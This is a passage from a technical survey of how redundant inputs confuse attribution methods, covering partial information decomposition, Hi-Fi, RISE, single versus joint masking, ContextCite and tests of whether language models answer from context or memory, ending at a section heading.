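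Liardi and colleagues describe a similar objection to Williams and Beer's measure. If two inputs are independent coin tosses and the output consists of both results, the measure gives 1 bit of redundancy, although the inputs share no information. MMI also gives 1 bit, while Bertschinger and colleagues' measure gives 0.

The third measure may still not be right in every case. For the AND of two independent coin tosses, Van Santen and colleagues report that it gives 0.311 bits of redundancy, the largest possible amount, while the smallest is 0. They argue that both values are defensible because the three mutual informations don't show whether the 0.311 bits that each input carries have the same content. An analyst who reports redundancy should therefore name the measure and give the range that other measures allow.

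### Why PID becomes inconsistent with three inputs

With more than two inputs, redundancy and synergy can combine. For instance, a fact might be available from the first input alone or from the second and third together. The decomposition has 18 parts and seven equations for three inputs, and 7,579 parts and 31 equations for five.

More seriously, reasonable requirements for a measure of shared information contradict each other. Suppose a record has two independent yes-or-no entries and a check bit, which is 1 when exactly one of the entries is 1. The output is a code that identifies the whole record. Any two of the three values determine the third, so the output carries only 2 bits.

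Any two columns are also independent, so they should have no redundancy. Yet each column's bit is available from the other two together. The decomposition must therefore contain three parts of 1 bit each:

- the part available from column 1, or from columns 2 and 3 together;
- the part available from column 2, or from columns 1 and 3 together;
- the part available from column 3, or from columns 1 and 2 together.

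They add up to 3 bits, but the total is only 2 bits. Rauh and colleagues used this example in *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) to show that no PID can satisfy Williams and Beer's axioms, keep every part nonnegative and have the identity property. The identity property means that when the output is a copy of two inputs, their redundancy equals the mutual information between them.

Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, prove that no alternative rule for adding up the same parts works in general. They take three independent records of the same kind. The first input holds the first entry of every record, the second input holds the second entries, and the third holds the check bits. The output consists of the first entry of record one, the second entry of record two and the check bit of record three.

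Each of these bits is again available from one input or from the other two together, so the parts are the same as before. But the three bits are now independent, so the total is 3 bits instead of 2. Since the same parts can have different totals, no formula can calculate the total from the parts. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) does propose a modified sum for the narrower case in which the output gives all three inputs.

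An auditor can often avoid the problem by merging columns into two groups, such as location columns and all the others. Van Santen and colleagues show that the two-input equations and limits hold for any such pair of groups.

### Applying PID to a model's output

An audit should use the model's output as the target of the decomposition, not whether the applicant later defaulted. If income predicts default but the lender's model ignores it, a decomposition of default will still attribute information to income, because it measures how income relates to borrowers' defaults rather than to the model's output.

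Even with the right target, PID can't identify which of two exact copies a model uses. In the credit example, half the applicants are at (0,0) and half at (1,1), so each input carries 1 bit of information about the output, and the two together also carry 1 bit. The smallest and largest possible redundancy are both 1 bit, so every nonnegative PID gives 1 bit of redundancy and no unique or synergistic information, whether the model outputs $x_1$, $x_2$, their mean, their OR or their AND.

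This correctly describes the lender's log, in which either input could account for the whole output. But like conditional Shapley values, it gives no information about the model beyond what is in the log.

PID is more informative when the copies are noisy. Suppose income differs from the district for 10 percent of applicants, with 5 percent at (1,0) and 5 percent at (0,1), and the rest still split evenly. If the model is $f = x_1$, the district determines the output and carries 1 bit. Income differs from the output one time in ten, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so income carries 0.531 bits. Income adds nothing once the district is known, so every nonnegative PID for this model gives 0.531 bits of redundant information, 0.469 bits unique to the district, and zero for both income's unique information and synergy.

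| Model | Redundant | Unique to district | Unique to income | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f = x_1$ | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0 | 0 |
| $f = x_2$ | 0.531 | 0 | 0.469 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.900 | 0 | 0 | 0.469 |
| OR | 0.758 | 0 | 0 | 0.234 |
| AND | 0.758 | 0 | 0 | 0.234 |

For the other models the choice of measure could matter, but the three definitions above happen to agree in every row.

More than half of the information about $f = x_1$ is redundant, although this model does not use income. Redundancy therefore does not show that a model used both inputs. The unique parts are more useful because they can distinguish $x_1$ from $x_2$ through the applicants whose district and income differ.

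OR and AND have identical decompositions, although only OR has functional redundancy. They match because swapping every 0 and 1 turns one model into the other and leaves this population unchanged, and information doesn't depend on how the values are labeled. In a less symmetrical population the figures would differ, but the redundant part of PID still wouldn't mean functional redundancy. If both inputs are independent coin tosses, Bertschinger and colleagues' measure gives both OR and AND 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy.

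The unique part also shrinks as the copy improves. If income differs from the district in a share $\varepsilon$ of cases and $f = x_1$, the district's unique information is

$$\text{Un}_1 = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon).$$

| Share of applicants whose inputs differ | Redundant | Unique to district |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.531 | 0.469 |
| 5% | 0.714 | 0.286 |
| 1% | 0.919 | 0.081 |
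| 0.1% | 0.989 | 0.011 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model is the same in every row, so a small unique part doesn't show that the model relies only slightly on an input. The unique part may be small because another column in the data predicts the output nearly as well.

Small parts are also hard to estimate. According to Van Santen and colleagues, the usual estimate of redundancy minus synergy from $N$ records is too low by about $(L-1)^3/(2N\ln 2)$ bits when the two inputs and the output each have $L$ levels. With 1,000 records, the error is 0.0007 bits for binary variables but about 0.53 bits for variables with ten levels. The larger error could hide most of the redundancy in a typical table of grouped incomes and regions.

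### LOCO and the Hi-Fi split

Information is not the only possible currency. Leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO) measures how much an input improves a regression. If $\epsilon(Y\mid Z)$ is the mean squared error of the best prediction of $Y$ from a set of inputs $Z$, the LOCO importance of another input $X$ is

$$L_Z(X) = \epsilon(Y\mid Z) - \epsilon(Y\mid X,Z),$$

where $Z$ contains all the other inputs. The analyst fits one regression with $X$ and one without it, so LOCO concerns what the data can predict, unlike removing an input from a fixed model. Two exact copies both score zero.

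*Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues, 2025) introduces Hi-Fi (High-order Interactions for Feature Importance), a method meant to recover what LOCO misses. Hi-Fi calculates $L_z(X)$ for different subsets $z$ of the other inputs and compares the smallest value, the largest value, and $L_\varnothing(X)$, the value with no other inputs.

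- The unique part is the smallest value.
- The redundant part is $L_\varnothing(X)$ minus the smallest value.
- The synergistic part is the largest value minus $L_\varnothing(X)$.

The unique part is the same as MinShap when predictive value is measured by explained variance, since both take an input's smallest contribution. Hi-Fi adds the other two parts, which helps when inputs are copies. In the credit example with exact copies, the output has a variance of ¼. Each input explains all of that variance on its own and none of it once the other input is included, so Hi-Fi gives each a unique part of 0 and a redundant part of ¼.

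Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues first tested Hi-Fi on artificial data with a known structure. The outcome was a sum of several terms, including two hidden variables, $a_1$ and $b_1$. The regression could use $a_2$ and $a_3$, which correlate with $a_1$, and $b_2$ and $b_3$, which correlate with $b_1$. The correlations are the same size in both groups, but $b_2$ and $b_3$ correlate positively with each other (0.5) and $a_2$ and $a_3$ negatively (−0.5). These correlations imply the following amounts of explained variance.

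| Input | Alone | LOCO | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b_2$ | 0.250 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.087 | 0 |
| $b_3$ | 0.090 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.087 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0.250 | 0.563 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.313 |
| $a_3$ | 0.090 | 0.403 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.313 |

LOCO gives $b_3$ a score near zero because $b_2$ already supplies most of the information in $b_3$. Scoring each input alone misses the synergy between $a_2$ and $a_3$. In the experiment, Hi-Fi classified both pairs correctly and also identified two inputs that affected the outcome only through their product.

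They then applied Hi-Fi to about 4.75 million simulated particles, where the task was to tell protons from pions. LOCO picked out velocity and momentum. Hi-Fi also found the scattering angle and the signals from two energy detectors informative but redundant with velocity and momentum, which fits the physics of how particles scatter and lose energy. In data on the quality of 6,497 wines, LOCO similarly gave density, chlorides and volatile acidity less importance than Hi-Fi did. The wine data have no known right answer, so that result shows only that the methods differ.

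### How Hi-Fi relates to PID

Hi-Fi uses PID's vocabulary, and Van Santen and colleagues worked out in November 2026 how far the two agree. They studied a version of Hi-Fi that uses conditional mutual information instead of prediction error. For two inputs, this version is a valid PID with the smallest redundancy and synergy of any nonnegative PID, and MMI has the largest.

They call the smaller of a PID's redundancy and synergy its "overlap". Hi-Fi's overlap is always zero because it reports only the difference between redundancy and synergy. In the example of the two credit bureaus, which has 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, Hi-Fi reports neither and counts 1 bit as unique to each file.

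The choice of measure also matters for ordinary noisy copies. Suppose two inputs are each a copy of the output with 10 percent of values flipped independently. Hi-Fi gives 0.320 bits of redundancy and 0.211 unique bits for each input. MMI and Bertschinger and colleagues' measure give 0.531 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 0.211 bits of synergy. Of these measures, only Hi-Fi implies that each input carries information the other lacks.

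Van Santen and colleagues conclude that the cautious choice of PID depends on the claim. A positive redundancy from Hi-Fi is safe to report because every nonnegative PID gives at least as much. Hi-Fi's unique information is only an upper limit, so MMI is the cautious choice for claims about unique information.

With three or more inputs, Hi-Fi's numbers often can't all belong to the same decomposition. Van Santen and colleagues generated random distributions and checked whether any nonnegative PID had zero overlap on every pair that Hi-Fi examines. No such PID existed for 21 to 79 percent of the distributions with three inputs, depending on the type of distribution, and for 51 to 100 percent of those with four.

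The search for subsets can also miss redundancy. To avoid trying every subset, Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues suggest adding inputs one at a time and stopping when none makes a significant difference. Suppose a model returns $x_1$, a second column holds a random bit, and a third is 1 when $x_1$ and the random bit differ. The second and third columns together determine $x_1$ exactly, but neither helps alone. The one-at-a-time search therefore stops immediately and assigns $x_1$ 1 bit of unique information, although all of it is redundant. But Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues got the same results from this search and the exhaustive one on their datasets, so such cases may be rare in practice.

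### Repetition in language model reasoning

Researchers have applied PID to fairness audits and, more recently, to the text that language models write while working on a problem. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) uses PID to find steps in that text that repeat earlier ones. The two inputs are the current step and all the steps before it, and the target is the final answer. The method converts the text into numerical vectors, groups the vectors into categories and estimates Bertschinger and colleagues' version of PID.

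A step's score is its redundancy minus the larger of its unique information and its synergy, with an optional weight on the subtracted term. A step that only restates earlier reasoning has no unique information or synergy, so its score is positive. A step that calculates something new should score lower.

On a benchmark with labelled redundant steps, this score was over 10 percentage points more accurate than methods based on text similarity or on information gain alone. Halder and colleagues also counted the repetitive steps in each solution. On a set of school mathematics problems, the rank correlation between the resulting index and reasoning length was 0.91 for QwQ-32B, 0.95 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.73 for GPT-4.1. Longer solutions have more steps to count, so the index may partly measure length.

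A smaller model reasoned more efficiently, as graded by another language model, when it was fine-tuned on solutions with less repetition on average. The correlation between repetition and graded efficiency was −0.97. The smaller model's performance on the problems stayed largely the same.

These results describe how much information the written steps contain about the answer. If step 7 repeats a sum from step 3, PID will classify the repeated sum as redundant, but the model may have read the sum from step 7 when it wrote the answer. As with the credit inputs, one would have to change the text to find out which step the model used.

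### RISE and the problem of zero scores

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a score for parts of a prompt, such as instructions or retrieved passages. Their method, RISE (Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation), gives each part $C_i$ its conditional mutual information with the model's output $T$, given all the other parts, as a share of the total:

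$$\text{RISE}(C_i) = \frac{I(C_i;T\mid C_{\setminus i})}{\sum_j I(C_j;T\mid C_{\setminus j})}.$$

The full formula adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Sengupta and colleagues describe this quantity as a part's unique contribution, but in PID terms it is the unique information plus the synergy.

Two properties stated for the scores conflict. The first is that exact duplicates both score zero, because neither adds anything once the other is known. The second is that adding redundant text to a prompt leaves the scores of the existing parts unchanged.

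Suppose a prompt contains two independent yes-or-no facts, A and B, and the output reports both. Each fact adds 1 bit given the other, so each scores ½. If we add a second copy of A to the prompt, A should still score ½ under the second property because the copy is redundant, but it should score 0 under the first.

| Part of the prompt | Information added last, before copying | RISE | Information added last, after copying | RISE |
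|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Copy of A | – | – | 0 | 0 |

The formula gives 0, so the second property is false for copies, though it holds for added text that is unrelated to the output and the rest of the prompt. The error is serious for an auditor because anyone who can repeat a passage can reduce its score to zero. After A is copied, B appears to account for the whole output, although half of it still depends on A being somewhere in the prompt.

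The same problem arises in the paper's opening illustration. Someone asks the way to a café. One person says to turn left, a second repeats the advice and a third gives different directions. Sengupta and colleagues write that a good explanation would credit mainly the first person and give the second almost nothing. Their formula has no way to favour whoever spoke first, and it gives both of them zero.

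The experiments don't show that RISE has an advantage over removing each part of the prompt in turn. In a test with GPT-2 on 30 examples, both methods ranked the parts of each prompt, and the researchers compared the effect of deleting the top two with that of deleting the bottom two. The two methods had identical averages and standard deviations on this measure and on a measure of how far credit splits between overlapping passages. Both did much better than attention weights, which measure how strongly the model weights each part of the prompt internally.

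Another comparison used 20 question-answering examples with duplicated and paraphrased text. RISE split credit between duplicates more than attention did (0.50 against 0.29, where lower is better), and its rankings were the least stable of the three methods. Sengupta and colleagues say this instability is expected because RISE is designed to move credit away from copies.

The paper's appendix handles copies better by scoring a group of parts together. The score, $I(C_g;T\mid C_{\setminus g})$, is the information about $T$ that the whole group adds to the rest of the prompt. The two copies of A together score 1 bit, the same as A did before it was duplicated.

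## Removing inputs one at a time and together

An auditor can score a group of copies together by removing all of them from a model's input and checking whether the output changes. Auditors more often remove one input at a time. When inputs are redundant, the two tests can give opposite results.

### Necessity and sufficiency

An input is necessary if removing it alone changes the output, and sufficient if it produces the output with every other input at baseline. Necessity and sufficiency can also be measured by degree. For the refused applicant at (1,1), the district's necessity is how far the risk score falls when the auditor removes it, $1-f(0,1)$. Its sufficiency is how far the score rises from the baseline when the auditor adds it alone, $f(1,0)$.

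| Model | Fall without district | Rise with district alone | Fall without income | Rise with income alone | Fall without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f = x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $f = x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The district's two scores come from the queries at (0,1) and (1,0), which together distinguish all five models. Neither query is enough by itself. For example, removing the district lowers the output by 1 for both $x_1$ and AND, and doesn't change it for $x_2$ or OR.

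Leave-one-out gives both inputs an attribution of 0 under OR, because each removal leaves the other copy in place. An auditor who took these attributions as measures of importance would conclude that neither input mattered. With $k$ copies, removing any $k-1$ of them leaves the applicant's score at 1, and the score falls to 0 only when all $k$ are removed together.

Joint removal lowers the score by 1 under all five models, including the two that use only one of the inputs. It therefore shows that the refusal depended on the information the copies share, but not which copy the model used. When the copies are exact, joint removal also has the practical advantage of producing an applicant at (0,0), like many the lender has seen, whereas single removals produce applicants who never appear in the data.

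With three or more inputs, testing each one separately can miss a dependence altogether. If a model refuses anyone with at least two of three warning marks, an applicant with all three is still refused after any one mark is removed, and no single mark is enough for a refusal. Each mark therefore scores zero for both necessity and sufficiency, the same as an input the model ignores. Removing any two marks together reverses the refusal.

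Similar failures occur outside credit scoring. *CoverSynth* (2026) generates test questions for search systems and measures necessity as the share of evidence passages whose removal makes a reader's answer wrong. It notes that redundant evidence can lower this share. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests a team in which every agent has an identical clone. Leave-one-out scores collapsed because the clone could do the missing agent's work. In a separate case with redundant agents, a reference calculation credited two of them with 3 and 11 points, while leave-one-out gave them 0 and 8.

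### Planted copies

In *Learning What Matters*, Allchin (2026) trained small transformer language models to answer questions about 32 short blocks of text, each holding one record. Allchin ran both tests on these models, knowing how many blocks held the answer. When only one block did, hiding it changed the model's answer in 98 percent of cases, and hiding a random other block never did.

When the record had several identical copies, hiding any one of them no longer changed the answer. Hiding everything except one block was more informative, because each copy still produced the right answer on its own. The sets of usable blocks that Allchin found this way matched the true sets exactly in 70 to 82 percent of examples and included at least one correct source in more than 99 percent. Allchin notes that the answer shows which copies the model could use, but not which one it did use.

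Sufficiency tests can also mislead. In another task, the first record pointed to a second, which pointed to a third that held the answer. When Allchin hid the first two records, the models often copied the only value still visible. This made the third record look sufficient, although with the whole text visible the models relied on the first two to pick the right value.

### How Yuan and colleagues found copies in real documents

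An auditor has to find the copies of a fact in a company's annual report, because no experimenter put them there. Yuan and colleagues first listed the facts each question requires. A question about a ratio, for instance, requires a numerator and a denominator. Their annotator, the language model Claude, then searched the document for every place that states a required fact by itself.

The sample included 220 questions from MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark about long PDFs, and 200 from MMDocRAG, in which systems choose evidence from a list of candidate quotes. Of 154 test questions from MMLongBench-Doc, 30 (19.5 percent) had strict copies. In 16 of those 30, a copy was in a different medium from the original, usually a sentence restating a chart. In MMDocRAG, a quote outside the official evidence supplied a required fact by itself in 28.1 percent of questions.

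An earlier development sample from MMLongBench-Doc gave a much higher rate, 42.6 percent of 54 questions. Yuan and colleagues say chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. They suspect their annotation may have been more inclusive while they were still settling the rules, and they rely on the later sample.

The two human reviewers checked 60 of the questions without seeing Claude's labels. They confirmed strict copies in all 15 MMLongBench-Doc questions labelled as having them and in 13 of the 15 from MMDocRAG. But in each benchmark, both reviewers found copies in two of the 15 questions labelled as having none. With so few questions checked, the true share of questions with copies among those labelled as having none could be anywhere from 4 to 38 percent.

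Copies also distort scores for citing evidence. In MMDocRAG, 11.4 percent of the citations that the official scoring counted as wrong pointed to a strict copy of the right fact. Crediting copies reversed the order of 11.4 percent of system pairs among the 65 better systems. GPT-4.1-mini fell from 10th to 21st place because the original scoring had given it credit for citing several copies of the same fact.

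### Masking one copy or every copy

For the main experiment, Yuan and colleagues used 56 questions whose fact had a copy on another page and 98 control questions whose fact seemed to appear in only one place. Each model received six pages per question, which for the 56 questions always included both the official source and a copy. The researchers covered text with grey boxes or, for the text-only model, replaced it with a placeholder, then counted how many previously correct answers stayed correct.

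| Model | Correct before masking | Still correct, official source masked | Still correct, every known copy masked | Survived the first mask but not the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% | 55.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 46.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% |

For 41 to 56 percent of these answers, masking only the official source would wrongly suggest that the answer didn't depend on the fact. In one case, the answer stayed at 92 when the source was masked and changed to 72 when every copy was masked. Masking random text of the same total area changed only 3.7 to 10.1 percent of answers, so the loss of visible text can't explain most of the effect.

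The samples are small. The figure for GPT-6.1 is 13 of 32 answers (95 percent confidence interval, 23 to 59 percent). Yuan and colleagues chose the questions so that a copy was always present, so the results don't estimate how often single masking fails in general. Inputs that include a copy are not rare, however. For half of the questions with a copy on another page, a standard text search returned both the official source and a copy in its top five pages.

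InternVL3 and GPT-6.1 failed a validity check that the researchers had set in advance. If masking works, few answers should survive when their only source is masked. The researchers set the limit at 20 percent, counting only control questions that the model couldn't answer without the document. The share that survived was 11.6 percent for Qwen3-4B, 14.0 percent for Qwen2.5-VL, 20.4 percent for InternVL3 and 28.4 percent for GPT-6.1. By the researchers' rule, the masking method is therefore not validated for InternVL3 or GPT-6.1.

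The researchers then read the surviving answers. In 8 of InternVL3's 11 cases and 14 of GPT-6.1's 19, the fact was still on the pages, for example in a picture that the boxes had not covered. Such answers survive both masks, so they make the measured effect too small. This explanation is persuasive, though they found it only after seeing the results.

When several regions of an input contain the same fact, masking one region tests whether that region is necessary, and masking all of them tests whether the answer depends on the fact. Yuan and colleagues distinguish both tests from the question of which copy the model read. Neither test answers that question, because the results can be the same whichever copy the model read. Answering it requires looking inside the model, for instance by ablating its internal components.

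If masking a chart doesn't change the answer, an auditor can conclude that the chart was unnecessary, but not that the answer came from outside the document. EVICT, a method for deciding when a model should decline to answer, masks the region the model cites and rejects the answer if it stays the same. If Qwen2.5-VL always cited the official source, EVICT would reject 86 percent of its correct answers to questions with copies, compared with 16 percent for the controls.

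Benchmarks can have the same problem. DocAttriBench masked each part of a page in turn to find the evidence for an answer, and filtered out ambiguous questions. Of the source questions that Yuan and colleagues had annotated, it kept 68 percent of those without copies and 37 percent of those with copies. Yuan and colleagues didn't have the filtering records, so they can't be sure that the filter caused this difference. If it did, the benchmark under-represents the questions on which masking one region is least reliable.

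### Random removals and ContextCite

An auditor can also remove random combinations of passages instead of one passage at a time. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) keeps each sentence of a text with probability one half and records how likely the model still is to give its original response. It repeats this for 32 or more combinations, then fits a weighted sum that predicts the response's log-odds from the sentences present, and each sentence's weight is its score. The fit uses lasso, which sets most weights to zero, because a response usually depends on only a few sentences.

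Two copies can't hide each other completely here, because some of the random combinations leave out both. But the scores still shrink quickly. Suppose the log-odds are higher by $L$ whenever at least one of $k$ copies is present. With a given copy present, the full $L$ is always there. Without it, the $L$ disappears only if the other $k-1$ copies are missing as well, which happens with probability $1/2^{k-1}$. An ordinary least-squares fit to many combinations therefore gives each copy a weight of

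$$\frac{L}{2^{k-1}}.$$

Two copies get $L/2$ each, for a total of $L$, but four copies get only $L/8$ each, for a total of $L/2$. The total falls as copies are added, whereas Shapley values for copies always add up to the full effect. Lasso pulls small weights further towards zero.

Yuan and colleagues found this kind of splitting when they ran ContextCite on their documents with Qwen3-4B. On average, the official source scored 32.8 in the 44 control questions and 10.1 in the 24 questions with copies, where the copies together scored 30.6. The source's best rank among the text blocks fell from an average of 2.7 to 13.0. The rankings changed considerably when the number of combinations rose from 64 to 128, so the averages are more reliable than any one document's scores.

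Cohen-Wang and colleagues anticipated that a weighted sum might fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest leaving some random combinations of sources out of the fitting and checking whether the fitted sum predicts them. This check works for two or three copies, but with ten, random combinations almost never remove every copy at once, and ProxySPEX's random masks have the same problem.

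### Removing copies that software finds

Joint removal requires a list of copies, which auditors rarely have. Yuan and colleagues build the list automatically with Qwen2.5-VL. The model extracts the fact supplied by the region under test, along with key words and numbers. A text search finds other passages that might contain the same fact, and the model checks whether each one states it by itself. The researchers then mask the original region and every passage that passes this check.

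| Share of correct answers that survive | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official source masked | 86.2% | 76.9% | 76.0% |
| Automatically found copies masked too | 37.9% | 34.6% | 32.0% |
| All annotated copies masked, as whole blocks | 24.1% | 23.1% | 20.0% |
| Every block with a key word or number masked | 20.7% | 19.2% | 8.0% |

For each model, the automatic method closed about 78 percent of the gap between masking one source and masking all the annotated copies. Masking the same amount of unrelated text changed survival by less than 5 percentage points.

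Across whole documents, the detector found 47 percent of the pages with copies, or 55 percent after a reviewer rechecked its apparent false alarms, short of the 70 percent target. Masking worked better than these figures suggest because only the copies among the six pages the model saw had to be masked. If the model gives the same answer after automatic joint removal, the auditor can't rule out that the detector missed a copy.

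Masking every block that contains a key word or number removes the answer at least as often as the automatic method does, but it covers three times as much area. Only 27.5 percent of the extra blocks it covers are copies, compared with 60.6 percent for the automatic method. It also changes the correctness of 9.5 percent of the control answers, compared with 3.3 percent for the automatic method. An auditor using it would therefore find it harder to tell whether an answer changed because the fact was gone or because other useful text was masked too.

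### Memory as a copy that the auditor can't remove

A model sometimes gives the same answer even after every copy of a fact has been removed from the document. Yuan and colleagues judged that five of the control answers GPT-6.1 still gave after removal came from its recall of the public source. Knowledge from training can act as another copy of the fact, which remains when text is removed from the prompt.

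In the five example models, let $x_1 = 1$ if the document states a fact and $x_2 = 1$ if the model remembers it. The auditor can change $x_1$, but $x_2$ stays at 1, so the auditor can observe only $f(1,1)$ and $f(0,1)$. If the answer disappears without the document, the document was necessary. If the answer stays, the model might have relied on memory alone ($x_2$), or either source might have been enough (OR). To distinguish these, the auditor would need the output of the same model without the memory.

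Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, avoided this problem by changing facts instead of deleting them. They took questions that models had answered when given retrieved passages, replaced a date or number throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. They classed an answer as coming from the passages if the model gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original. After one such edit, a model still gave 1977 as the year of *Smokey and the Bandit*, although the passages now said 1952.

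By this test, between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of the classifiable answers came from memory, depending on the model. In the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2 percent for the smallest model to 13.3 percent for the largest. Among models that cited sources regularly, answers from memory included citations about as often as answers from the passages.

The test depends on changing every copy of the value. In an early version, Abbas and colleagues edited the passages but not their titles, so a model could read the original date in a title and be classed as using memory. Editing the titles and dropping questions that contained the value reduced the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B was classed as using memory from 18.7 to 8.2 percent.

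The rate also depends on the size of the change. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6 percent when the false dates were two to five years from the truth and 16.3 percent when they were 120 to 200 years off, presumably because the model rejected implausible dates. The test shows which source the model follows when the two disagree. That isn't quite the same as which source it used when they agreed, since a model might take a correct date from a passage but reject an absurd one.

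### Detecting answers from memory

Abbas and colleagues then checked whether attribution scores for the unedited answers could predict the results of this test. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random answer from memory above a random answer from the passages. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Checking whether a passage supports the claim | 0.452–0.553 |
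| ContextCite (Qwen2.5-7B only) | 0.507 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.541–0.667 |
| Removing all the passages | 0.619–0.751 |
| Change in the model's uncertainty at the disputed value | 0.697–0.877 |

Leave-one-out did badly partly because of redundancy, since the value may remain available in another passage or in memory whichever source produced the answer.

The best method in the table runs the model on the same answer with and without the passages and compares its uncertainty at the disputed date or number. If the passages hardly reduce that uncertainty, the model had probably already learned the value in training. Averaging over the whole sentence weakens this signal by including words that aren't in dispute. Comparing the model's full probability distribution over words at the same position did equally well, and both methods averaged about 0.79 across the six models.

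But a model that knows a value may not be relying on its memory of it. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the edited passages in 191 of those. On these 220 claims, the method's AUROC fell to 0.651. An auditor also wouldn't know in advance which number to examine. When the researchers scored every number in an answer and took the most suspicious one, AUROC dropped from 0.760 to 0.668. They concluded that the method isn't accurate enough to act on, because more than half of the answers it flagged would be false alarms.

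Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, controlled the memory directly by fine-tuning models on a set of cybersecurity texts. Each test question came with six relevant passages, three from those texts and three from texts the models had not seen in fine-tuning. They used graded versions of the two tests to measure how well an attribution method picks out the important passages. Writing $A$ for the share of questions answered correctly,

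$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{A_{\text{top only}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{top removed}}}{A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{none}}}.$$

The subscripts show which passages the model sees, and "top" means the passages the method ranks highest. If the risk score replaces accuracy, the formulas give the same figures for the five credit models as the table of rises and falls above.

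The real results often fell between the mean and OR. For Qwen3-32B before fine-tuning, the three passages that a method called TracLLM ranked highest had a sufficiency of 1.00 and a necessity of 0.44. These three alone provided the whole benefit of the six passages, but when they were removed, the other three still provided more than half of it.

Agreement between each model's rankings before and after fine-tuning was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. Trinh and colleagues treat this change as a fault because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score even if the model has learned the same fact. That is reasonable for a score meant to identify supporting evidence, but the change may be correct for a necessity score, since a model that has learned a fact may no longer need the passage.

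Four attribution methods were also adapted to predict whether each passage came from the fine-tuning texts. The best was right 52 percent of the time, where random guessing would give 50 percent. Redundancy may explain some of this failure. The methods treat a low score as a sign that the model had already learned the content, but a passage also scores low when another passage in the prompt repeats it.

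### When the mask itself changes the output

The way an input is removed can itself change the output, although all these tests assume that the change comes from losing the information. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a secret code in about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of irrelevant text and asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to find it. The model found the code in 96 to 99 percent of trials when the irrelevant text was visible. When Liu blocked the model's attention to that text but kept every remaining word at its original position, the success rate fell to between 48 and 54 percent.

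An auditor who masked text in this way could easily conclude that the irrelevant text had been important. Liu attributes the drop to long gaps between positions, which did not occur in the model's training. The effect was smaller in a smaller model. In Allchin's much shorter texts, blocking attention to a record gave the same result as overwriting it with filler in all 200 examples checked.

Replacing an input with blank space can itself lower a model's accuracy. On a multiple-choice exam, Liu measured 59.1 percent accuracy for one model with no added text, 57.5 percent with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0 percent with the same length of whitespace. Liu recommends comparing any masked condition with one that has visible neutral text in the same positions.

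Deleting text altogether avoids the gaps but can change the meaning of what is left. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a text that says where John lives, then where Charlie lives, then that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. Sengupta and colleagues point out that removing the user's question disrupts the output regardless of the evidence, so removal scores can attribute most of the output to the question.

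If an auditor replaces one copy of a fact with a false version and leaves another copy intact, the text contradicts itself. In Liu's shorter tests, the models found the code at least 97 percent of the time when no other statement gave a different code for the same item, but only 25 to 52 percent of the time when at least one did. A changed answer after such an edit therefore does not show that the model needed the original copy, because the contradiction may have caused the change.

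Images raise similar problems. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) found that ablation results on medical images varied with the values that replaced the missing pixels, and that there was no clear way to choose the right values. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reviews several remedies. Software can fill the gap with realistic content, but this may introduce new errors. Developers can also retrain the model on masked inputs or give it a dedicated way to handle missing regions, but the auditor would then no longer be testing the deployed model.

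Joint removal needs care because it takes out more text than removing a single copy. Yuan and colleagues' random masks of equal area are the natural control, and auditors can use their single-source questions to check that the mask hides the fact. When removal also shortens the prompt, the auditor can put random text of the same length in its place. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends this control for studies of worked examples in prompts, where it takes one extra model run per example. Asking the question without the document takes about the same number of runs and identifies answers the model can give without it, which would remain under any mask.

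## Finding which copy a model read

Masking every copy of a fact can show that an answer depended on the fact, but not which copy the model read. Philosophers face a similar problem when an event has more than one possible cause, and their solutions suggest what to look for inside a model.

### Two rocks and one bottle

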